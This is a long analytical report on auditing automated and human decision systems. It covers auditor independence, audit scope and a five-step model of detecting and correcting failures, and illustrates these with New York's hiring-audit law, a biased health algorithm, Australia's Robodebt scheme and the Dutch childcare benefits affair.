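# Audits of automated and human decisions: auditor independence, detection of serious failures, and correction

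## What an audit of decisions is and what it has to achieve

An audit of decisions is a structured examination of decisions, or of the system that makes them, against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. The decisions may concern people (who gets an interview, a loan, a benefit payment) or hazardous systems such as an aircraft or a chemical plant. Software makes some of these decisions, staff make others, and very often staff act on what the software shows them.

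Audits exist because the people affected by a decision can see little beyond their own case. When an office refuses a claimant a benefit, she sees one letter and cannot tell whether the office refused ten thousand others for the same wrong reason. The head of the office may not know either.

### Where audits come from

In a financial audit, the older tradition, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts so that investors can rely on figures they cannot check themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has pressed auditors to stay independent since its creation in 1934. A separate tradition looks for discrimination. In a paired test, two applicants who differ only in one trait, such as race, approach the same landlord or employer, and researchers compare the answers. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development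 developed the original paired tests in the 1970s, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). An accountant works with the company's knowledge and usually with its help, but the landlord or employer in a paired test must not know about it.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using such tests on software. They opened with SABRE, a booking system that favoured the flights of its owner, American Airlines, on travel agents' screens. In 1984 a US regulator required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria. For modern platforms, they described five audit designs, ranging from reading the code to their preferred design, paying large numbers of ordinary users to run searches and hand over the results. Sandvig and colleagues expected an algorithm audit to usually target one named company, whereas the housing tests had estimated how common discrimination was among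 landlords in general. Latanya Sweeney, cited in lecture slides from Penn HCI, had already found in 2013 that ads on Google hinted at an arrest record 25% more often when the name sounded Black than when it sounded white.

### What counts as an audit

BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the British edition of the current international standard ISO 19011, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the auditee meets the criteria. The auditee is the organisation whose decisions or system the auditor examines. The criteria are the rules or standards the auditor judges it against, such as a statute, a contract term or the organisation's own manual. The final draft, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines a finding as the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria,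 and a conclusion as the auditor's overall judgement based on all the findings. The auditor reports the findings and conclusion to whoever asked for the audit, which may be the auditee itself, a customer or a regulator.

ISO wrote this guidance for management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to run itself. It can be used for other purposes if the auditors have the right competence. The focus on management systems matters because an office can follow its manual exactly and still decide claims wrongly if the manual is wrong.

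In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define AI evaluation as empirical assessment that establishes the safety properties, capabilities and risks of models and systems. The result may be a number, such as an error rate of 4%. An audit also needs a criterion, because 4% can't be judged a pass or a fail until someone has specified how much error the rules allow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is about the companies that build the most capable AI models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to cover hardware and governance as well as software. They warn against "abstraction errors", their term for testing one part in isolation and drawing conclusions about the whole.

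An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. It covers the effects a system may have on people, including those that no audit criterion mentions, and the organisation responsible for the system usually carries it out. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Outsider Oversight* but do not apply it very strictly, since one of their examples of a third-party audit is a human rights impact assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar.

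A regulator conducts an inspection under legal powers, which typically let it demand records and impose penalties afterwards. An inspection may include an audit. For online platforms, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) treats the technical audit as one part of an inspection.

People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself. Nearly two thirds proposed an approach to auditing rather than applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not explain the auditor's position or qualifications.

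### Who carries it out, and whether to believe them

In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines itself. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, recounts how Amazon reviewed its own hiring algorithm and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone acting for the customer, examines a supplier, as when a city buying face recognition software checks it for bias under the contract. A third-party audit comes from a body outside the auditee, its customers and its suppliers. For instance, the newsroom ProPublica analysed scores that the company Northpointe sold for predicting reoffending, and showed that they wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Raji and colleagues point out that journalists' work is not conventionally counted as auditing,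 but by the definition used here it counts if it states its criteria and ends in a report.

Sources differ on how to classify an outside auditor whom the auditee pays. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls such contractors second-party and keeps "third-party" for people with no contract with the auditee. ISO's notes classify an audit "on behalf of" the organisation as first-party but list certification bodies as third-party. This report calls any audit by an outside body third-party, whoever pays for it. The label therefore doesn't show whether an auditor is independent, and readers of an audit report have to check separately who paid.

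A dispute over pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, shows why an auditor's independence matters. Outside researchers examined the company's code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and presented the work at an academic conference. Pymetrics marketed the study as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many members of that research community objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. This objection doesn't depend on whether the study's results were correct.

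The international ethics code for accountants, IESBA (2025), separates independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind, or independence in fact, when no outside influence compromises her judgement. She has independence in appearance when a reasonable and informed outsider would see no circumstances serious enough to suggest that her judgement had been compromised. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* explains that appearance matters because outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly, so their confidence has to rest on what they can see. For example, *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that an auditor who is enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit that programme. Even if she did it fairly, nobody else could know that she had.

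Internal auditors often have the best access to the system and are closest to the people who could fix it, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard their audits as credible and independent.

### Software, staff and the two together

An auditor of software can take a refused claim, change only the claimant's surname and run the claim again. If the program always gives the same answer to identical claims, any change in the answer is due to the surname. The auditor can repeat this test on thousands of claims overnight.

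A caseworker who gets the same file twice remembers the first time, so tests of people use matched applicants or matched files. The matching is never perfect because, as Sandvig and colleagues observe, any two human testers are likely to differ in more than the one trait under study. However, an auditor can ask a caseworker what she did when a payslip was missing, or whether her manager told her to clear thirty files a day. Her answers may be mistaken or self-serving, but they can lead the auditor to causes that no log file records.

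To rerun software, the auditor needs the version that made the decisions and the data it used, and both may be gone. Sandvig and colleagues noted that a platform which tailors its pages to each user may never produce the same page twice, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Reading the code is a poor substitute because harmful behaviour can arise from the combination of a program and its data, with nothing suspicious in either alone. The code can also be hard to interpret. Part of Reddit's ranking code was public, and expert programmers still disagreed openly about what it did.

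Many decisions combine automated and human judgement. Davis and colleagues describe a child welfare screening tool whose risk scores workers can accept or override. An auditor has to compare the final decision with the score before anyone changed it. Testing only the scores won't show whether workers override them, or for which families, and examining only the workers may lead her to blame them for a pattern that came from the scores. IESBA's code lists automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output even when other information casts doubt on it, among the hazards to accountants' judgement. There is no obvious reason why caseworkers should be immune. Yet most measures cover only the software. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

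### Serious failures and superficial findings

Suppose software in a benefits office calculates each claimant's monthly income and a caseworker signs off the result. The law requires the office to average earnings over the year, but the software adds up the payslips dated in the current month. People paid every four weeks receive thirteen payslips a year, so one month contains two payslips and their income appears to double. The caseworkers see a high income and sign, and the office stops the benefit. This is a serious failure because the decisions are unlawful and harm many people. A fault that harmed only a few people would also be a serious failure if the harm were grave, such as an eviction.

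The same office requires a supervisor to date every refusal. An auditor pulls 60 files and finds the date missing from 12. A finding is superficial if the repair would not change any decisions, and here the office can fill in the dates in an afternoon and every refusal will stand. This test takes some care to apply. The dates might be missing because no supervisor ever looked at the files, which would be a more serious problem.

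ISO's draft defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. If the audit's criteria come from the office manual and the manual omits the averaging rule, the auditor will count the missing dates as nonconformities but not the unlawful refusals. Even a careful auditor could then report only twelve minor gaps in an office that breaks the law every month.

### Five steps from failure to correction

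For an audit to help the claimants, five steps must succeed. The payslip fault must be within the audit's scope, and the auditor must get the evidence that would reveal it, recognise it as a fault and report it. Then somebody must act on the report. Suppose that there are 100 serious failures across many such offices, and that each step succeeds for 80% of the failures that passed the previous one.

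| Step | How the payslip fault could drop out | Failures left of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | The contract covers record-keeping and leaves out the income calculation | 80 |
| Evidence reached | The office hands over its policies but no payslips | 64 |
| Fault recognised | The auditor takes the doubled income for a real pay rise | 51 |
| Fault reported | The finding disappears between the draft and the final report | 41 |
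| Someone acts | The office accepts the finding and never changes the software | 33 |

The overall share is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, or about 33%. Multiplying only the first four rates gives the detection rate, the share of the serious failures present that an audit finds and reports, which is 41% here. The 80% figure is illustrative, and real rates will differ between steps. Each rate applies only to failures that got past the previous step, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are unrelated. All five rates must describe the same failures, however, so a recognition rate measured on easy faults cannot be combined with an access rate for hard ones.

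Even if each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the office corrects only 59% of its failures. To correct 80% of them, each step has to succeed about 96% of the time. The share of failures corrected also can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If only one in five serious failures is in scope, the other four go uncorrected even when testing and follow-up are perfect.

Real audits have fallen short at different steps. The US standards agency NIST fell short at the first step, because for years it regularly tested face recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups. By Raji and colleagues' account, it therefore overlooked that the products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners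 had supplied training data and models, which limited what the auditors could examine. HireVue, another seller of candidate screening, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of an outside audit and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

An auditor's independence can affect every step of an audit, so it is not a separate step. A company that chooses its auditor may also negotiate the scope, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to soften the draft report. The following sections cover the steps in order, starting with scope because a fault outside it has no chance of being found later.

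## Setting the scope so that a serious failure would count

The scope of an audit is the written statement of what the auditor will examine, over what period and against which criteria. It is usually part of the contract. Many scopes give only a subject and a period, such as "the income calculation, January to June". This is too vague, because an auditor could check the calculation for speed and security and never compare it with the law.

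A safer method is for the person commissioning the audit to start by listing the failures that would make the system unfit for use. For each one, she notes how much of it would be disqualifying and what evidence would reveal it. Then she lists what the audit leaves out. She should do all this before anyone sees the results, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to argue that a particular fault was minor.

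### A short list for a benefits system

Suppose a ministry runs software that recalculates past benefit payments and sends repayment demands. A short list, with thresholds invented for the example, might look like this.

| Failure | Disqualifying if | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Any rule in the software has no basis in the statute | An outside lawyer compares each rule with the statute and reads all the legal advice the ministry holds, drafts included |
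| Wrong debts | More than 1 in 100 demands is over €50 too high | The auditor recalculates a random sample of debts from payslips and bank records |
| Unequal error rates | One group's rate of wrong demands is over 1.25 times another's | The auditor splits the same sample by sex, ethnicity, disability and first language |
| No working appeal | The ministry collects money while an appeal is open, or loses an appeal and leaves the same error in other cases | The auditor follows 50 appeals from the first letter to the outcome |

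The evidence on wrong debts has to come from outside the software, because an auditor who recalculates a debt from the ministry's income figures will get the same answer as the ministry. For unequal treatment, the list compares error rates because a count of demands is hard to interpret. One group may receive twice as many demands because its members were overpaid more often, but that would not explain why 2% of the demands sent to native speakers were wrong, compared with 8% of those sent to everyone else. The number of appeals is also ambiguous, since it may be low because the decisions are good or because nobody can understand the letter.

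The exclusions need the same care. A useful exclusion might read: "This audit does not cover the firms that collect the debts, or how the fraud team chooses whom to investigate. Internal auditors examined debt collection last year, but nobody has examined the fraud team." Without those sentences, a minister who reads a favourable report may well assume it covers the fraud team too.

No list of failures can be complete, so the contract can also require the auditor to report any other serious failure she comes across. This requirement is easy to add and removes the excuse that a fault was out of scope.

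### What New York's hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, has a much narrower scope. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software. An employer that screens candidates with software covered by the law must have an independent auditor (the next section gives the law's definition) test the software every year, and must publish a summary of the results.

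The required test is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

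A ratio of 0.80 is also the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US federal agencies use in discrimination cases. A lower ratio generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no threshold. In a worked example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

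The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every group, given enough applicants. So would a tool that chose the strongest 30% of the men and the weakest 30% of the women. Under the federal guidelines that the city cites for its calculation, an employer whose ratio is low is expected to show that the procedure is related to the job, but the city left that part out. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the same ones, for review.

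When a tool gives scores, an audit can also miss a disparity in who is selected. The auditor must calculate each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants, but employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio between them is 0.33. The rules would not require the auditor to report that second ratio.

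### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register, and some employers had erased an earlier audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

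Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. A year earlier, Wright and colleagues examined 13 reports and found that only nine of 386 ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. The two results are compatible because the 53% is a share of audits and the 2% is a share of ratios. The department's model report contains 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, about 42% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups, which the section on sample sizes discusses. In the department's example of a résumé tool, the lowest ratio (0.789) belongs to a group of 17 applicants, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90.

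Missing data may be a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. Auditors have to state how many such applicants there were but leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could move the results. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 45% of the most selected group. The published ratio is 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. Now suppose another 50 applicants gave no race. If all of them were Black, the ratio would be 0.59 if the tool rejected them all (a selection rate of 40/150) and 1.33 if it selected them all (90/150).

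Under that extreme assumption, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues admit that this assumption is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little to do with real applicants. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from actual use of a tool, but 16% used test data. The rules permit test data when there are too few records, and the city has set no standard for it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so they were in effect auditing the lottery described above. Others used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

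Historical data can also mislead, because the rules let employers that use the same tool pool their records, even when they hire for different kinds of jobs. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, and nearly all of those reports were about HireVue tools.

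People still drew broad conclusions from these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", in some cases when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

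### Why so few employers posted one

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

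The roughly 95% of employers for which no audit was found were not necessarily breaking the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of staff. The law can therefore cover one employer's use of a piece of software but not another's, and each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that the law did not apply, or uses no such tool. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

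Employers also have a reason to withhold an audit with bad results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit built on the employer's own published ratios could cost far more. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below four-fifths. If they are right, the published ratios are better than those of hiring tools in general, and nobody can use them to calculate how common discrimination by hiring software is.

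### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A scope can also fail when the criterion resembles the system's purpose but differs from it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the best-known case. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score based on past insurance claims and did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% led to automatic referral.

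The program's actual task was to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did that well for both races. Among patients with a middling score, Black patients cost about $5,100 and white patients about $5,000. An auditor who checked only whether the program predicted cost accurately and equally well for both races would have passed it.

Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records as well as bills for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the referral threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care, so the program scored them as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above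 the threshold, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to exceed it.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, and this removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the program, asking the company to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it.

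The decisive test required little, because the hospital already held the records. Somebody had to list "sick patients do not get the extra care" as a failure in the audit's scope, then look for evidence of sickness that did not come from the bills.

### Robodebt

In Australia, several reviewers examined a system while it was sending unlawful debt demands, and the demands continued for years. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income recipients declared each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient could not supply payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that. But the law bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

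Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no income. Her annual income is A$26,000. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she truthfully declared nothing. This is the reverse of the payslip example, where the law required averaging and the software did not average. In 2021 a Federal Court judge said the scheme, now known as Robodebt, had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people.

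The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, traced who had looked at the scheme and what they had seen. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with it. The next year's cabinet proposal nevertheless said that no new legislation was necessary.

After a wave of complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. It focused on how the department had introduced the system: whether the letters were clear, whether people could get help by phone, and whether it was fair to expect them to find old payslips. The investigators also asked about legality, and received both the 2014 advice and new advice, written that January, which accepted averaging as a last resort. Officials told them that the proposal had changed since 2014, though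 it still included averaging. In an April report, the Ombudsman recommended improvements to the service and described the debts as accurate on the information the department had at the time, but did not say whether averaging was lawful. Ministers cited the report in defence of the scheme. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, and it recommended a statutory duty on departments to assist such investigations.

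So the decisive question, whether averaging was lawful, did come up, and the investigators had a document that pointed to the answer. They had two conflicting opinions from the same department and did not press for a ruling. If the scope had listed "unlawful rule" as disqualifying, they would at least have had to write either that averaging was lawful or that they had reached no conclusion. A minister would have found it much harder to present the second statement as evidence that nothing was wrong.

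Other checks failed in different ways. In 2017 the department hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme and paid it more than A$850,000, but never received a final report. From March 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the individuals concerned, did not appeal to the level where decisions are published, and kept averaging for everyone else. An auditor following the last row of the list, on appeals, would have looked for this pattern. The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, as the government conceded a test case in court.

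### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a branch of the tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €500 short on her share could owe the full €10,000. The authority's fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. Tens of thousands of families got into financial trouble, and some lost their homes.

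Each reviewer examined only part of the problem. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families who had used a single childminding agency. He found that the tax authority had treated them with disproportionate harshness and recommended compensation. In a memo that March, a lawyer inside the tax authority had written that it had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. The Ombudsman was right about the 232 families, but his investigation did not cover how many others there were. The Data Protection Authority investigated the use of nationality and concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had discriminated, for example by including whether an applicant was Dutch in the model that selected applications for checking. It did not have the power to assess whether the repayments were proportionate.

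The highest administrative court did face that question in repeated appeals. For years it held that the statute required the authority to reclaim everything, but it reversed itself in October 2019.

Before October 2019, a careful lawyer checking the software against the statute as the courts read it would have found no fault in the all-or-nothing rule. To catch the failure, an auditor would have needed a criterion based on harm, for instance that no family should have to repay many times the amount it got wrong. This report's definition of a serious failure therefore includes grave harm as well as unlawfulness. The parliamentary committee that examined the affair concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that basic principles of the rule of law had been violated. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the executive, and complained that ministers had often given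 parliament incomplete or late information. The government resigned the following month.

### The case for narrow scopes

Defenders of narrow audit scopes argue that a single fixed test gives comparable results across organisations, and that small organisations can afford it and a regulator can enforce it.

Comparability is an advantage in principle, but New York has not achieved it. A group's selection rate divided by the highest rate cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 62% of the audits, it was unclear what job the tool was for. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules do not specify how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, and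 leave these choices to the auditor or a future standard. Tighter rules could fix much of this and would make the ratio more comparable, but that is no reason for auditors to examine only the ratio.

The defenders are partly right about cost. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to run the required tests. A study of whether a tool picks good employees seems much harder to automate. A firm with 20 staff could not pay for such a study and would have too few hires to learn anything from it. However, the vendor sells the same tool to many firms and could pay for the study once. Some of the most valuable questions also cost little to answer. The Australian legal advice already existed, and reading it takes less time than checking whether the letters are clear.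 Recalculating debts from payslips is expensive, and a commissioner with a small budget may have to choose between a good sample of debts and a wide list of failures. She should then record which one she gave up.

Enforceability is probably the best of the three arguments. An inspector can check in minutes whether a ratio is on a website, but she can do little to enforce a general duty to be fair. Such a rule also needs a known set of organisations that it covers, however, and if it aims to stop discrimination, it needs a minimum result. Local Law 144 has neither. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action in its first two years. New York's State Comptroller has since audited the city's enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the audit as critical. The city may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t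 Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More fines would probably lead to more published audits, but these would still contain only impact ratios.

A contract can include both a fixed test and a list of failures. New York could keep its ratio, define it properly, and require employers to state beside it what nobody has tested. An employer that published a reassuring ratio of 0.95 would then also have to state that there is no evidence that the tool picks people who can do the job. Some employers would publish that statement without embarrassment, but others might ask the vendor for the evidence.

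## What laws and standards require of an independent auditor

The law often limits who can be chosen as the auditor, but the limits vary a great deal. For example, EU law bars a firm that wrote an online platform's compliance procedures in the spring from auditing them that autumn, while an Illinois law on AI developers has no express rule against the same arrangement.

### Company audits as a yardstick

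The rules for auditors of company accounts are a useful benchmark because legislators have revised them for decades, usually after a scandal. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

The act bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that client eight named kinds of service during the audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. Most other services need approval from the company's audit committee, a group of directors who may not take other fees from the company. The committee, not the managers who prepared the accounts, hires, pays and supervises the auditor. The partner who leads the audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely.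 The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years.

EU Regulation 537/2014, which covers the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers, also limits how long a firm can audit the same client, normally to ten years. A member state may allow up to 20 years if the client puts the contract out to tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms jointly. After reaching the limit, the firm must wait four years before auditing that client again. Fees for permitted extra services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years, so a bank that pays €1 million a year for its audit can buy at most €700,000 of other services from the same firm.

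The ban on designing internal controls over financial information lasts longer than the ban on other services. The auditor may not do this work in the year under audit or the year before. A firm that designed a bank's controls in March 2027 therefore can't audit the bank's accounts for 2027 or 2028. Accountants call the danger a self-review threat. An auditor who found a weakness in controls she had designed would have to report her own mistake.

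### The rules side by side

The tables below compare these two sets of rules with five others:

- Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, on audits of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software.
- The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on developers of the most capable AI models.
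- The EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale.
- ISO/IEC 42006:2025, a standard for firms that certify AI management systems.

The first table covers ties between the auditor and the auditee.

| Rules | Financial interest | Other services | Years of service | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company audits | No direct stake and no material indirect one | Eight kinds off limits during the audit | Lead partner five years, firm unlimited | May not depend on the result |
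| EU company audits | No material direct stake | Long list off limits in the audited year, control design also in the year before | Firm ten years, with extensions | May not depend on the result; 70% cap on other services |
| EU platform audits | No conflicts of interest; no specific rule on shares | No related services for 12 months before and after | Firm ten consecutive years | May not depend on the result |
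| New York City hiring audits | No direct stake and no material indirect one during the audit | No past or present role in using, developing or distributing the tool | No limit | No rule |
| Illinois AI audits | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other | No rule | No limit | May not depend on the result |
| EU AI Act notified bodies | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | No consultancy that conflicts with the assessments | No limit | No specific rule |
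| ISO certifiers | Duty to manage threats from ownership and finance | No management system consultancy | No limit | No specific rule on payment by result |

The second covers the auditor's skills and powers, and who controls the appointment.

| Rules | Expertise | Access | Who appoints | Who pays | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company audits | Licensed accountants in a registered firm | Officers may not mislead or coerce the auditor | Audit committee | Company | PCAOB |
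| EU company audits | State-approved auditors | National company law | Shareholders, usually on the audit committee's advice | Company | National authority |
| EU platform audits | Risk management and technical skill | All necessary data, systems, staff and premises | Platform | Platform | No dedicated body |
| New York City hiring audits | No rule | No rule | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | No dedicated body |
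| Illinois AI audits | Demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer | Developer | No dedicated body |
| EU AI Act notified bodies | Staff with relevant AI knowledge | Documents and data, the model itself as a last resort | Provider | Provider | National notifying authority |
| ISO certifiers | Competence in AI and in auditing | Documents, records, sites and staff | Client | Client | Accreditation body |

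In all seven cases, the audited organization or its supplier normally pays the auditor, and the next section examines whether that changes what auditors find. The rules differ more on who appoints the auditor. Company law takes that decision away from management, while the newer rules for platforms and AI developers leave it to the company without specifying who inside should decide.

### Online platforms in the EU

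Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a yearly audit at the platform's expense. The auditor must not have sold the platform any non-audit service "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell one in the 12 months after. The promise matters because an auditor who hopes to win a consulting contract after the audit has a reason to be lenient.

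The word "related" narrows the ban, so a firm could apparently earn a large sum from the platform for unrelated tax advice, subject only to the general requirement that it have no conflicts of interest. There is no equivalent of the 70% cap.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) includes training, software development, content moderation and consulting on internal controls among related services. Even a one-off test of a moderation system counts if a firm ran it for the platform's internal purposes. The firm that audits the platform's accounts can still carry out the platform audit. This exception keeps the largest accounting firms in the market, but the platform audit may be a small addition to a much larger contract with the same client.

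Platforms may hire several firms, since few auditors understand both recommendation algorithms and fundamental rights. Each firm and subcontractor must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly. A small research group could therefore test the algorithm while an accounting firm examines the paperwork.

The platform checks whether its auditor meets these conditions, using evidence such as certificates and declarations. This is weaker than company law, where independent directors choose the auditor and a public body inspects it. But the European Commission requires the platform and auditor to attach their contract and any other agreement about the audit to the audit report, so regulators can see whether the platform restricted the work. The platform also may not interfere in how the auditor chooses samples.

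The platform does have some influence over the audit criteria, though, so even an auditor with no ties to it can end up applying a lenient standard. The auditor must base the criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose the law requires a platform to handle complaints in a timely manner, and the platform's own benchmark is 30 days. If the auditor accepts that the platform met this benchmark but thinks 30 days is far too long, the Commission advises her to give a "positive with comments" conclusion and put her doubts in the comments.

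### Hiring software in New York City

The rules under Local Law 144 define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They disqualify any auditor that has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify any auditor that, at any point during the audit, has an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that wants to use the tool.

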